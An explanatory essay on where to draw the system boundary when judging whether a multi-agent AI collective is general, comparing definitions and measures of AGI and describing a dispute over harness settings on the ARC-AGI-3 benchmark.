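# Drawing the system boundary when deciding whether a distributed AI system is general

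## What does it mean to ask whether a distributed AI system is general?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the cognitive work people do. Definitions vary, but nearly all require a single identifiable system to examine. Developers now often build AI products from several programs that pass work to one another, which makes it less clear what the definition applies to. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave a small example in a December 2025 paper, revised in May 2026. A user asks agent A for a financial report. Agent A has agent B search for source material, agent C parse documents, and agent D run code for the analysis. Agent A then writes the summary from their results.

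The DeepMind researchers attribute the ability to do financial analysis to A, B, C and D together. B finds documents but does not extract anything from them. D can compute a growth rate only after C has pulled the figures from the filings. A can plan and write a report, though in the example it relies on the others for the numbers. One could just as well credit A with the ability, as we say an analyst can produce a report even though she uses a search engine and a spreadsheet. The example is an illustration without measurements, so it does not show how far A would get by itself.

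### The parts and the parties that run them

Each of the four agents contains a model, which is a trained network taken by itself. A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs other software to store files or run code. This software, called the harness (some authors write "scaffold"), feeds the model its inputs, keeps its memory, carries out its tool calls and manages its context, which is the limited amount of material the model can take in at once. A tool is an outside program or service that an agent can call, such as the code interpreter that D uses. An agent is a model, together with its harness and tools, pursuing a task over several steps.

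As the orchestrator, A also splits the task, assigns the pieces and combines the results. A router only chooses which agent should receive each request. If a developer replaced A with a router, it could send "extract the revenue table from this filing" to C, but nothing would break the report into pieces or put it back together.

An operator is the person or organisation that runs a component and can change it or switch it off. The four agents in the example need not share an operator. A bank could run A on its own computers, with a model it rents from an AI laboratory. B could belong to a search company, C to a small software firm and D to a cloud provider. If the software firm updates its parser and the new version misreads footnotes, the bank's reports get worse even though the bank has changed nothing. The four agents form a collective, which is a set of agents, possibly including people,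 whose joint work someone wants to assess. The system boundary separates what the assessor counts as part of the system from what she counts as its surroundings.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

The DeepMind researchers use the example to introduce patchwork AGI, meaning general capability that appears in a group of agents, none of which is general on its own. They hypothesize that AGI may first arrive in this form, before any laboratory builds a single general agent. They argue that safety research has concentrated on the single general system and given far too little attention to the alternative.

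Part of the case is that agents differ in their abilities and in what they have access to, so one can make up for what another lacks. For example, early versions of ChatGPT often proposed illegal chess moves, but a program that passed the position to Stockfish, a specialised chess engine, and relayed its answer would beat any human player.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier argues that developers will compress general models and adapt them to particular uses, because running a very general model for every specialised task is expensive. (Krier works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind and writes on the subject in a personal capacity.) He expects a mixture of agents and services with varying degrees of generality, many of them derived from a few large models. Common communication protocols make such a mixture easier to assemble, because a developer can connect an agent to a service someone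 else wrote without building a new interface for each pair. One example is the Model Context Protocol, which the AI laboratory Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI systems to data sources.

Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses*, an essay sympathetic to the hypothesis, describes how a collective of agents could work in parallel. When a company wants a new software feature, a single agent would write the code, check it and document it in sequence. In a collective, one agent could draft the design while another checks it for security flaws and a third checks it against regional data laws. The essay also gives the best reason for doubt. Companies already have permissions, budgets and lines of accountability, and it is easier to fit one agent into these, as a kind of remote employee, than to redesign the work around a network.

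These are all reasons to expect that people will build collectives of agents, but deciding whether a given collective is general requires a test.

### Recognising a patchwork

The researchers' criterion is that a network of agents routinely solves tasks that none of its constituents can solve alone, and does so across enough cognitive domains. It helps to write this out. Let N be the set of constituents, S(i) the set of tasks that constituent i routinely completes by itself, and S(N) the set of tasks that they complete together. The tasks that count are those in S(N) that lie outside every S(i):

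S(N) \ (S(1) ∪ S(2) ∪ … ∪ S(n))

If these surplus tasks cover enough domains, the network is a patchwork AGI. "Routinely" and "enough" are open to argument, since someone has to choose a success rate and a number of domains. But nobody can compute the surplus without first listing the network's constituents, and making that list means drawing boundaries inside the network as well as around it. Whether the financial report counts as surplus depends on the list.

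| What the assessor lists as constituents | Can one constituent complete the report alone? | Does the report count towards the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents A, B, C and D, each with its own model, harness and tools | No | Yes |
| A together with everything it can call, as one agent | Yes | No |
| Every model, harness and tool separately | No | Yes |

On the last row's list, D is already a small patchwork, because its model cannot execute code and its interpreter has nothing to execute until the model writes something. Almost every agent now in use would show a surplus of this kind, so the criterion would pick out ordinary software engineering. The middle row errs in the opposite direction, because an assessor who counts enough of the network as part of A will never find a patchwork, however many companies are involved. The researchers plainly mean the first list, which is sensible but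 depends on treating B, C and D as agents in their own right and not as A's tools.

The criterion also leaves out some collectives that fit the definition of patchwork AGI. A router might send each task to one of fifty specialists, such as one for tax, one for translation and one for chess. This collective covers fifty fields and none of its members is general, so it fits the definition. But some specialist can complete each of its tasks alone, so the surplus is empty and the criterion does not apply. An orchestrator could produce a surplus from the same specialists by combining them on a single task. It therefore seems best to read the criterion as a sign of one kind of patchwork, in which agents combine their work, and to allow that a collective might be broad without it.

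Even a well-chosen list may soon become inaccurate. The DeepMind researchers point out that operators can delete, restart and copy agents, and that agents can create sub-agents. For example, A could add a new helper halfway through the report.

### Drexler's services model

The idea that general intelligence might belong to an arrangement of systems predates the current generation of agents. In a November 2025 post that appears in New Savanna's *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things" that integrates with existing human macro-systems* (2025), Krier credits Eric Drexler with anticipating much of it. Drexler set out his model, Comprehensive AI Services, in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, when most writers on the subject pictured advanced AI as a single agent pursuing its own goals. He proposed looking at services, meaning the tasks that AI systems perform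 for someone, and treating general intelligence as a property of a flexible system of such services. The components would include task-focused agents, and no component would need to be general.

Drexler's argument depends on one service in the model, the development of new services. He argues that if a system can do any task on request, either with a service it has or with one it can build, then it is generally intelligent by any test of behaviour. His boundary is wider than the one around agents A to D because it includes the research and development that would produce a missing agent E. A gap in what the services can do today therefore does not count decisively against the generality of the whole. He also separates learning from competence. A service can perform a task well without learning from it, because the learning happens during development.

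Large language models pose the main difficulty for this picture. In 2019 it was reasonable to expect breadth to come from many narrow systems, each trained separately. Instead, laboratories trained single networks that could translate, write programs and answer legal questions. If one model can do all this, assembling separate services begins to look unnecessary.

Drexler has conceded part of the objection. He had argued that a single general agent would have to pack a great deal of complexity into one system, and he thinks language models weaken that argument significantly but not decisively. He replies that generality makes specialisation easier. Developers can adapt a general model to a role with further training or instructions, and the resulting service is cheaper and more reliable in that role than the unadapted model would be. On this account, there are still specialised services,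 but they are built on general models.

The reply is a good forecast of how companies will deploy AI, but it changes what we can learn about generality from the services model. Suppose that A, B, C and D all run on copies of the same model with different instructions and tools. Each agent is narrow because its operator has confined it to one job, but the underlying model may be broad. Whether "none of the parts is general" is true of this collective then depends on whether we count the agents or the models as its parts. Only experiments can show how much of the collective's breadth comes from the orchestrator's model.

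### An entity or a state of affairs

Krier goes further than Drexler and doubts that AGI has a boundary at all. In a September 2025 post, excerpted in New Savanna (2025), he expects AGI to be a distributed ecosystem of models with different capabilities and incentives, built by different companies and states. The November post compares it to markets and bureaucracies, which also process information on a scale that no person can. In the essay on bargaining, he writes that speaking of AGI as a single entity is like speaking of "Finance" as a single thing. On this view, AGI is closer to a state that an economy reaches than to an object that somebody switches on.

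Krier (2025) argues that no model can do everything itself, because computing costs money and context windows are finite. He also holds that people overrate individual intelligence and that most innovations have come from organisations and competition, although he grants that smarter agents help. *AGIs as collectives* makes a similar observation about humans. Each human is generally intelligent, but the cultural evolution of millions of them set humans apart from chimpanzees, and it may be useful to think of a large group of cooperating AI agents as one AGI in the same way. Unlike the members of a patchwork, however, individual humans are already general, so the human case shows that a collective can far exceed its members but leaves open whether narrow members can add up to a general whole.

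*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* disputes the economic framing, using Krier's remarks to illustrate a flaw common to many economic accounts of AI. The comparison in the title is apt because the halves of a brain divide their labour without a market, and we do not count them as two intelligences. How closely AI components will resemble those halves depends partly on engineering. Today's agents mostly exchange text, but Drexler, in AI Prospects' *Orchestrating Intelligence*, expects models to pass each other vectors, the numerical representations they use internally. Two models that shared their internal states this way would be harder to regard as separate parties than two that exchanged text.

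Krier's own position contains a tension. In an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, he prefers a definition that he attributes to Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, in which AGI is a system that does most of the standard cognitive tasks people typically do. He dislikes definitions that refer to economic impact because they make the existence of AGI depend on outside circumstances, so that a government could abolish AGI by banning it. But an ecosystem of models, products and firms also depends on outside circumstances. If a ban or a contract dispute cut A off from C and D, the collective would lose its capacity for financial analysis even though none of its models had changed. One can hold both views by specifying which components have access to which others and testing what they can do under those conditions, but this draws a boundary around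 the state of affairs and treats it as a system.

### What depends on the answer

The choice of boundary affects what people test before they allow an AI system into use. If the relevant unit is the model, its developer can examine it before release. If it is the collective of four agents, there may be nothing to examine until the bank connects them, and no operator has access to all the parts. Krier thinks policymakers who picture a single entity will favor a single regulator modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, when they should look at particular markets, sectors and products. He thinks testing models gets too much of the attention, not that it is pointless. The DeepMind researchers want both minimum safety standards for every agent that joins a network and monitoring of the network for sudden jumps in what it can do.

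Duties also depend on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose the report contains a false profit figure because C misread a table, D calculated correctly from the misreading and A presented the result with confidence. The DeepMind researchers note that when agents delegate decisions, there may be no single agent fully responsible for the outcome. They cite company law as a precedent because a firm can be held liable as one legal person without first dividing the blame among its employees. The precedent is limited because a firm has a registration, officers and a fairly definite list of who works for it, while four agents with four operators have none of these unless someone creates them. In *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Gharbawi raises the matter for financial regulators, observing that most discussion of AGI assumes it will emerge as a single entity. A supervisor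 who shared that assumption could inspect A thoroughly at the bank and never look at the parser.

Another question is whether a claim to have reached AGI is true. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that by reasonable standards generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. Krier, in the interview, says that they do not, because current systems are poor at learning on the job and at operating ordinary software such as a music production program. Much of this disagreement is about how high to set the standard. But the two sides could agree on the standard and still differ over what has to meet it, since a harness or another agent might supply the abilities that Krier says are missing. The Cosmos Institute essay reports that some long-time observers were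 willing to call Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, an early AGI, especially when it ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming work, even though the model is the same with or without the harness.

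## How do definitions of general AI measure breadth and depth?

Disagreements about whether AGI exists involve two quantities, breadth and depth. Breadth is the range of tasks or cognitive domains in which a system reaches a given standard. Depth is how well it performs in a domain, usually relative to some group of people, called the comparator. A chess engine has great depth and almost no breadth, while a chatbot that writes passable essays, programs and legal letters has considerable breadth at modest depth. Most definitions of AGI require both but measure them differently, and few define the "system" in much detail.

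### Depth as a rank among people

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out a grid that much later work builds on. The rows are levels of performance. The columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples are from the 2023 paper.

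| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
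| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None yet |

Assessors would compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means people who are literate and fluent in English. To earn a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues judged that the language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, and so rated them Emerging AGI overall.

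Two people who disagree about whether a model is AGI can both be right if they mean different levels. "Levels of AGI" puts an earlier claim that language models were already AGI in the Emerging row. It says Legg's definition, which Krier prefers, fits best with Competent AGI, one row down.

Morris and colleagues decline to specify what percentage of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high, though probably below 100, since people's abilities are uneven too. An assessor can show that a system falls short by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot. Showing that a system passes is harder because nobody can list every task, so Morris and colleagues want a benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks.

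"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate scale from capability. At level 1 a person controls the task and uses AI as a tool for mundane sub-tasks. The AI serves as a consultant at level 2, a collaborator at level 3 and an expert at level 4, where it leads the work and a person may perform some of the sub-tasks. At level 5 it acts without supervision. People can choose to use a very capable system at a low level of autonomy, as when a teacher lets pupils use it only to check their grammar. The paper has no rule for whether an assessor should subtract the person's share of the work at level 4 before rating the AI's capability.

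"Levels of AGI" also leaves unclear what kind of thing its grid rates. It uses "models" and "systems" more or less interchangeably. Llama 2 is a model, ChatGPT is a product built around one, and Siri combines several programs. The distinction matters for DALL-E 2, an image generator. The paper estimates that DALL-E 2 is an Expert narrow system because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but adds that it may be only Competent in practice because most users cannot write prompts that get the best out of it. The higher rating therefore assumes a user skilled at writing prompts.

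### Breadth in grades

The grid could classify both a system that does one thing and a system that does a third of what people do as narrow. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting an agent's impact requires knowing how general it is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, presents their proposal as a reply to the grid's binary division between narrow and general.

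Their grades run from G.1 to G.5, with G.0 for no ability in any domain. An agent at G.1 has mastered one task, as AlphaGo mastered Go. An agent at G.2 has mastered a closely related set of tasks. They put Waymo's self-driving car at G.2 because driving and navigation are related tasks within one domain. An agent at G.3 works across several domains that draw on different abilities, such as language and logic. G.4 covers the majority of human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them. The grades are meant to help regulators. Rules for a single sector may be enough for a G.2 agent, whereas problems with a more general agent can spread across sectors.

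The gain in breadth comes with some loss in depth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attach no percentile to their grades and instead use words such as "mastery" and "successfully" to indicate how well a system performs. They give ChatGPT-3.5 a G.3 for completing groups of tasks in different domains. On the older grid, ChatGPT was at about the level of an unskilled person on most tasks. The two ratings are compatible, but someone who saw only the G.3 might expect a more competent system.

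*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) handles unevenness another way, by adding stages for "specialized generalists" on the path from Emerging to Expert AGI. The paper's examples of the first stage are the medical systems MedPrompt and MedGemini. MedPrompt is a method of prompting GPT-4, with no separately trained model, so the rating applies to a general model together with a set of instructions for using it.

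Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are more explicit that they assess the agent, including its harness and tools. They compare ChatGPT-3.5 on its own with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, using tools. Both get G.3 for generality, but Claude scores one grade higher on each of the other three dimensions: autonomy, the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its power to affect its environment. Because the models also differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do expect one model's profile to vary greatly with the tools and surroundings its operator gives it. They therefore ask when one agent becomes a different agent, but leave the question open and recommend reassessing agents regularly in each deployment.

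### One total or a profile

A grade for breadth still requires a list of domains. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from correlations between test results. It defines an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Each of ten components counts for 10% of the score, and a score of 100% means AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), which newer models have since overtaken.

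| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

This score measures depth with thresholds. In science, a model earns one point if it gets a top mark in the Advanced Placement exam, which American pupils take for college credit, in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and two points if it does so in at least two. The induction test uses pattern-completion puzzles called Raven's matrices. A model earns nothing below the human median, one point between the median and the 90th percentile, and two points at the 90th percentile or above. It takes the test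 once in words and once in pictures, for a maximum of four points.

Skill beyond the top threshold adds no points. A model that proves new theorems gets the same ten points for mathematics as one that is only proficient, so its extra mathematical skill cannot make up for a poor memory. The total therefore measures breadth better than an average of raw test scores would.

The score is still a sum, however, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with zero for long-term memory storage and be badly impaired by "amnesia". They therefore recommend publishing the ten component scores along with the total. They also acknowledge that equal weighting is a choice, which they made to prioritize breadth and because nobody knows whether the abilities that matter most in people also matter most in AI systems.

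"A Definition of AGI" compares AI with one person. It rejects the combined knowledge and skill of all well-educated people as a standard, along with any measure of AI at the scale of an economy. The boundary of the tested system varies between items, with tools switched off for commonsense, arithmetic and textual working memory but search allowed for current affairs. This is sensible because search can hide a model's lack of memory, but no model can know this morning's news from its training. GPT-5 was also tested in its "Auto" mode. At release, OpenAI described GPT-5 as a system in which a router chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The score of 57% therefore seems to belong to a router and more than one model, although the table has a single row for GPT-5.

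Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, do without the total. Their group at Google DeepMind included Morris and Legg, and the framework is a sequel to the 2023 grid. It has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
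- executive functions, such as planning and holding back an impulse

Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

An assessor first gives the system a broad set of tasks for each of ten faculties. The tasks should be private so that a developer cannot train on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. The assessor then gives the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and access to tools. The system's profile is the percentage of the sample it outperforms in each faculty.

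Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human sample's median in any of ten faculties to struggle with at least some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half the sample in each one. They would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. The paper gives a method but no results for real systems, and its profiles are hypothetical. They also report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They favour testing the whole system with its built-in tools.

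The two DeepMind papers both use percentiles, but their percentiles mean different things. The newer comparator is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they have the particular skill. Suppose a fraction *s* of such adults can read computer code, and a system outperforms everyone who cannot, along with a fraction *p* of those who can. Its rank in the whole sample is then

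(1 − s) + s × p

If one adult in five reads code and the system is exactly average among them, it outperforms 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 of all adults. This puts it at the 90th percentile of the newer sample and the 50th of the older one. Its performance would count as Competent on the 2023 grid, but someone who applied the newer framework's figure of 90 to that grid would call it Expert. The gap between the two percentiles is small for abilities that nearly everyone has, such as recognising faces, and large for specialised knowledge.

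### Learning in place of performance

François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC puzzles, thinks that measuring skill is the wrong approach. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or enough hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula weights the tasks and adds up over different courses of training, but its core, for one task that the system learns to a set standard, is a ratio:

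generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge built into the system at the start, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. If two systems reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand, they score the same on a performance test. On Chollet's measure, the first is far more intelligent if both started with the same amount of relevant knowledge.

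An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, extended this idea in ARC-AGI-3, where the solver explores unfamiliar interactive environments. Hendrycks and colleagues relate these challenges to induction and adaptation, two parts of on-the-spot reasoning in their scheme that are together worth 5% of the total. Chollet regards these abilities as the essence of general intelligence, but in that scheme they have about half the weight of reading and writing.

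To fill in the denominator in Chollet's definition, an assessor also has to know what the system was given and what it has practised, and so has to decide whose knowledge and practice to count. Chollet separates the system that learns from the program it produces for a particular task. Stockfish, taken alone as a finished chess program, is very skilled but does not learn new games. If the boundary also includes the programmers who built it, the whole system can learn. Likewise, if the boundary is as wide as Drexler's, services that never learn can be part of a larger system that learns.

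### One profile under five definitions

These differences can change whether a system counts as general even when nobody disputes its boundary. For example, a single model with no tools and one operator might outperform 95% of skilled adults in nine of ten cognitive domains but fail every task in the tenth, which is retaining new information from one day to the next. Here, the ten domains have equal numbers of tasks and match the ten components of the Hendrycks score.

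| Definition | Result | Is the model general? |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Expert performance on 90% of tasks | Yes, if 90% counts as enough |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | G.4 | Mostly, one grade short of fully general |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 90%, with full marks in nine components | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | High in most faculties, doubtful in memory | Depends on how the assessor scores memory |
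| Chollet | Not enough information | Unknown |

The first verdict could easily change. If the assessor required 95% of tasks, the model would miss Expert AGI and every lower general level, because an unskilled person can remember yesterday's conversation and the model cannot. She might also refuse the rating because Morris and colleagues treat learning new tasks as a prerequisite for generality, arguing that a system that forgets overnight has not really learned a new skill.

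The fourth depends on how psychologists have divided the mind into faculties. Burnell and colleagues treat knowledge of facts and memory for events as parts of one faculty. The model excels at the first and fails at the second. An assessor who averages the two might place it above the human median, and its failure to remember events would then show only in the detailed results, or perhaps in its score for learning. Hendrycks and colleagues score memory storage as a separate component, so the model's zero is easy to see.

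Chollet's definition can't be applied to this profile because the profile shows how well the model performs but not how much practice it needed. Two models could have exactly this profile even if one learned from a thousandth of the other's data.

### Any structure qualifies, but where does it end?

Apart from Chollet's, these definitions rest mainly on what a system can do. Morris and colleagues make this their first principle, "capabilities, not processes", and conclude from it that an AGI need not think as humans do or be conscious. Burnell and colleagues also leave the underlying mechanism open. On this principle, a collective can qualify as readily as a single model. If agents A to D took a full benchmark together and reached the median of skilled adults on nearly every task, being four agents with four operators would not disqualify them. The patchwork hypothesis can therefore use an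 ordinary definition of AGI.

The same principle does not help an assessor decide what took the test. An assessor who sees only the answers measures everything that contributed to them. If A sends a question about contract law to an online service where a human lawyer replies, the answer is as good as if A had known the law.

The workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, can together do most of what a cognitive benchmark would contain. Morris and colleagues label it "General Non-AI" in their grid, which is surely right, but we could not tell that from its performance. We have to know that people do the work, which is a fact about process. It is also unclear where the grid would put a similar marketplace in which language models did 60% of the tasks and people did the rest.

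Another of their principles is that a system counts as AGI if it could perform the required tasks, whether or not anyone deploys it. This is reasonable for a single model. But a collective's abilities depend on which agents can reach one another, so the assessor has to say which connections she assumes. If potential includes connections that nobody has made, then any model able to call other agents has the combined potential of all of them, and the distinction between narrow and general loses most of its use.

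Other definitions can leave it unclear whether a single system must meet the standard. OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues discuss, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plural could mean that each system does so, or that many narrow systems do so together. By contrast, according to *Stop treating \`AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, asks for a single system that succeeds in at least three of five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols.

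Because of the word "single", a developer cannot enter one program for films, another for coding and a third for proofs. It is less clear whether she could enter the same three programs combined behind a router and a single chat window. Deciding this would require a test for when several components make up one system, and none of these definitions provides one.

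## Should a test cover the model alone or the model with the software around it?

A language model needs a harness to take any test with more than one step, and whoever builds the harness must decide how to present the task and how much of the past the model sees on each turn. Different choices can produce very different scores for the same model on the same tasks. This happened in the summer of 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar games, when OpenAI challenged the harness the ARC Prize Foundation had used.

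### ARC Prize's rules

A player in ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid, has a few possible actions and gets no instructions. It has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a news report on the launch in March 2026, gives the scoring rule for each level:

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The maximum score is 1, and later levels carry more weight. At launch, the human baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 20 actions and a model needs 40, the model gets 25% for the level. Only actions that change the state of the game count, so longer thinking doesn't lower a model's score.

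ARC Prize gave every model the same system prompt and kept custom-built harnesses off the official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not that of engineers who had built a system for the task. An experiment with Duke University supported the rule. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who wrote the harness had presumably done much of the learning that the game was supposed to test.

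### OpenAI's two settings

Every leading model scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI found Sol's result puzzling because the model had finished several commercial video games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI staff members blame much of the model's confusion on the harness, the software around the model.

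The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each action. On the next turn, Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes. But if it had worked out over several moves that a blue tile opens a door and hadn't put this in a note, it had to work it out again. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol eventually lost its early observations.

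OpenAI reran the games through its Responses API, which its customers use to build agents, with two settings turned on. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarised a long conversation where the official harness would have cut it off. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its harness for programming, and trains its models to work this way. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

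This near-tripling partly exaggerates the improvement in play because the formula squares the ratio of actions. On a level that a model finishes either way, dividing the number of actions by 1.7 can multiply the score by 2.9. But Sol also got further with the new settings. In one game it solved all six levels, while no leading model had solved any beyond the first under the official harness. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

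The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the semi-private ones, which ARC Prize does not publish and uses for official scores. Under the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the public games seem easier for it.

In a reply that The Decoder added to its article, Chollet conceded that tests could use general settings that a provider had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer could use. He still ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. Models from different providers would then run under different settings, but he thought this was tolerable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

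### Astra under two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives two sets of scores for OpenAI's new flagship model, one with the Standard harness and one with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts. All the scores below are for the semi-private set.

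| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
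| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

ARC Prize's headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, though using maximum effort for both changes little. Across effort settings, scores vary by 3.2 points on the adapter and 45.2 points on the Standard harness. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scores 34 points higher on the adapter than its best score on the Standard harness.

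That result is odd if the adapter helps mainly by preserving private reasoning, since a model that does no reasoning should have little to preserve. Compaction may account for much of the gain, but ARC Prize did not test the two features separately. It is also odd that Astra did worse on the Standard harness at low effort than with no reasoning. Perhaps a model that reasons briefly in private writes fewer notes and then loses the reasoning. This is a guess that a run varying only the notes could check.

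The adapter runs cost less at every setting. Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level under both harnesses, counting public games as well. On these, the adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes), since the model remembered what it had learned and spent less time rediscovering it.

ARC Prize also used the adapter when comparing Astra with people. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The announcement reports this as a finding about Astra, but ARC Prize measured it with OpenAI's memory management in place.

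Some press coverage compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, had made the same comparison in its own launch report. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score.

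ARC Prize resolved the dispute by agreeing to publish both results for future models. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now accepts scores from either harness and defines both. ARC Prize does not claim that either score shows Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals that the real world lacks.

### What the two scores measure

The case for the Standard harness is that it gives every model the same simple interface, so a developer cannot move up the leaderboard by building better software around a model. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve a game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

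But the same interface can suit some models better than others. One that keeps notes but deletes private reasoning favors a model that writes thorough notes over one trained to rely on reasoning that persists. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If it did, even the official scores of Sol and Opus 5 were not directly comparable.

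OpenAI argues that a test should match the conditions in which people use the model. Someone writing software with Codex never uses a version of Sol that loses its reasoning after every action. OpenAI gains from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that the effect is large. The adapter is also closer to the conditions of the human testers, who could remember their thinking from the previous move. Neither harness matches those conditions exactly, since the testers had no scratch pad and the Standard harness gives the model something like one.

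Results from testing a model as its developer deploys it may not apply to customers who deploy it differently. A bank that runs Astra in its own harness, without compaction, can't assume that the 99.9% applies. The 62.7% may not apply either, because the bank's harness could be better or worse than ARC Prize's.

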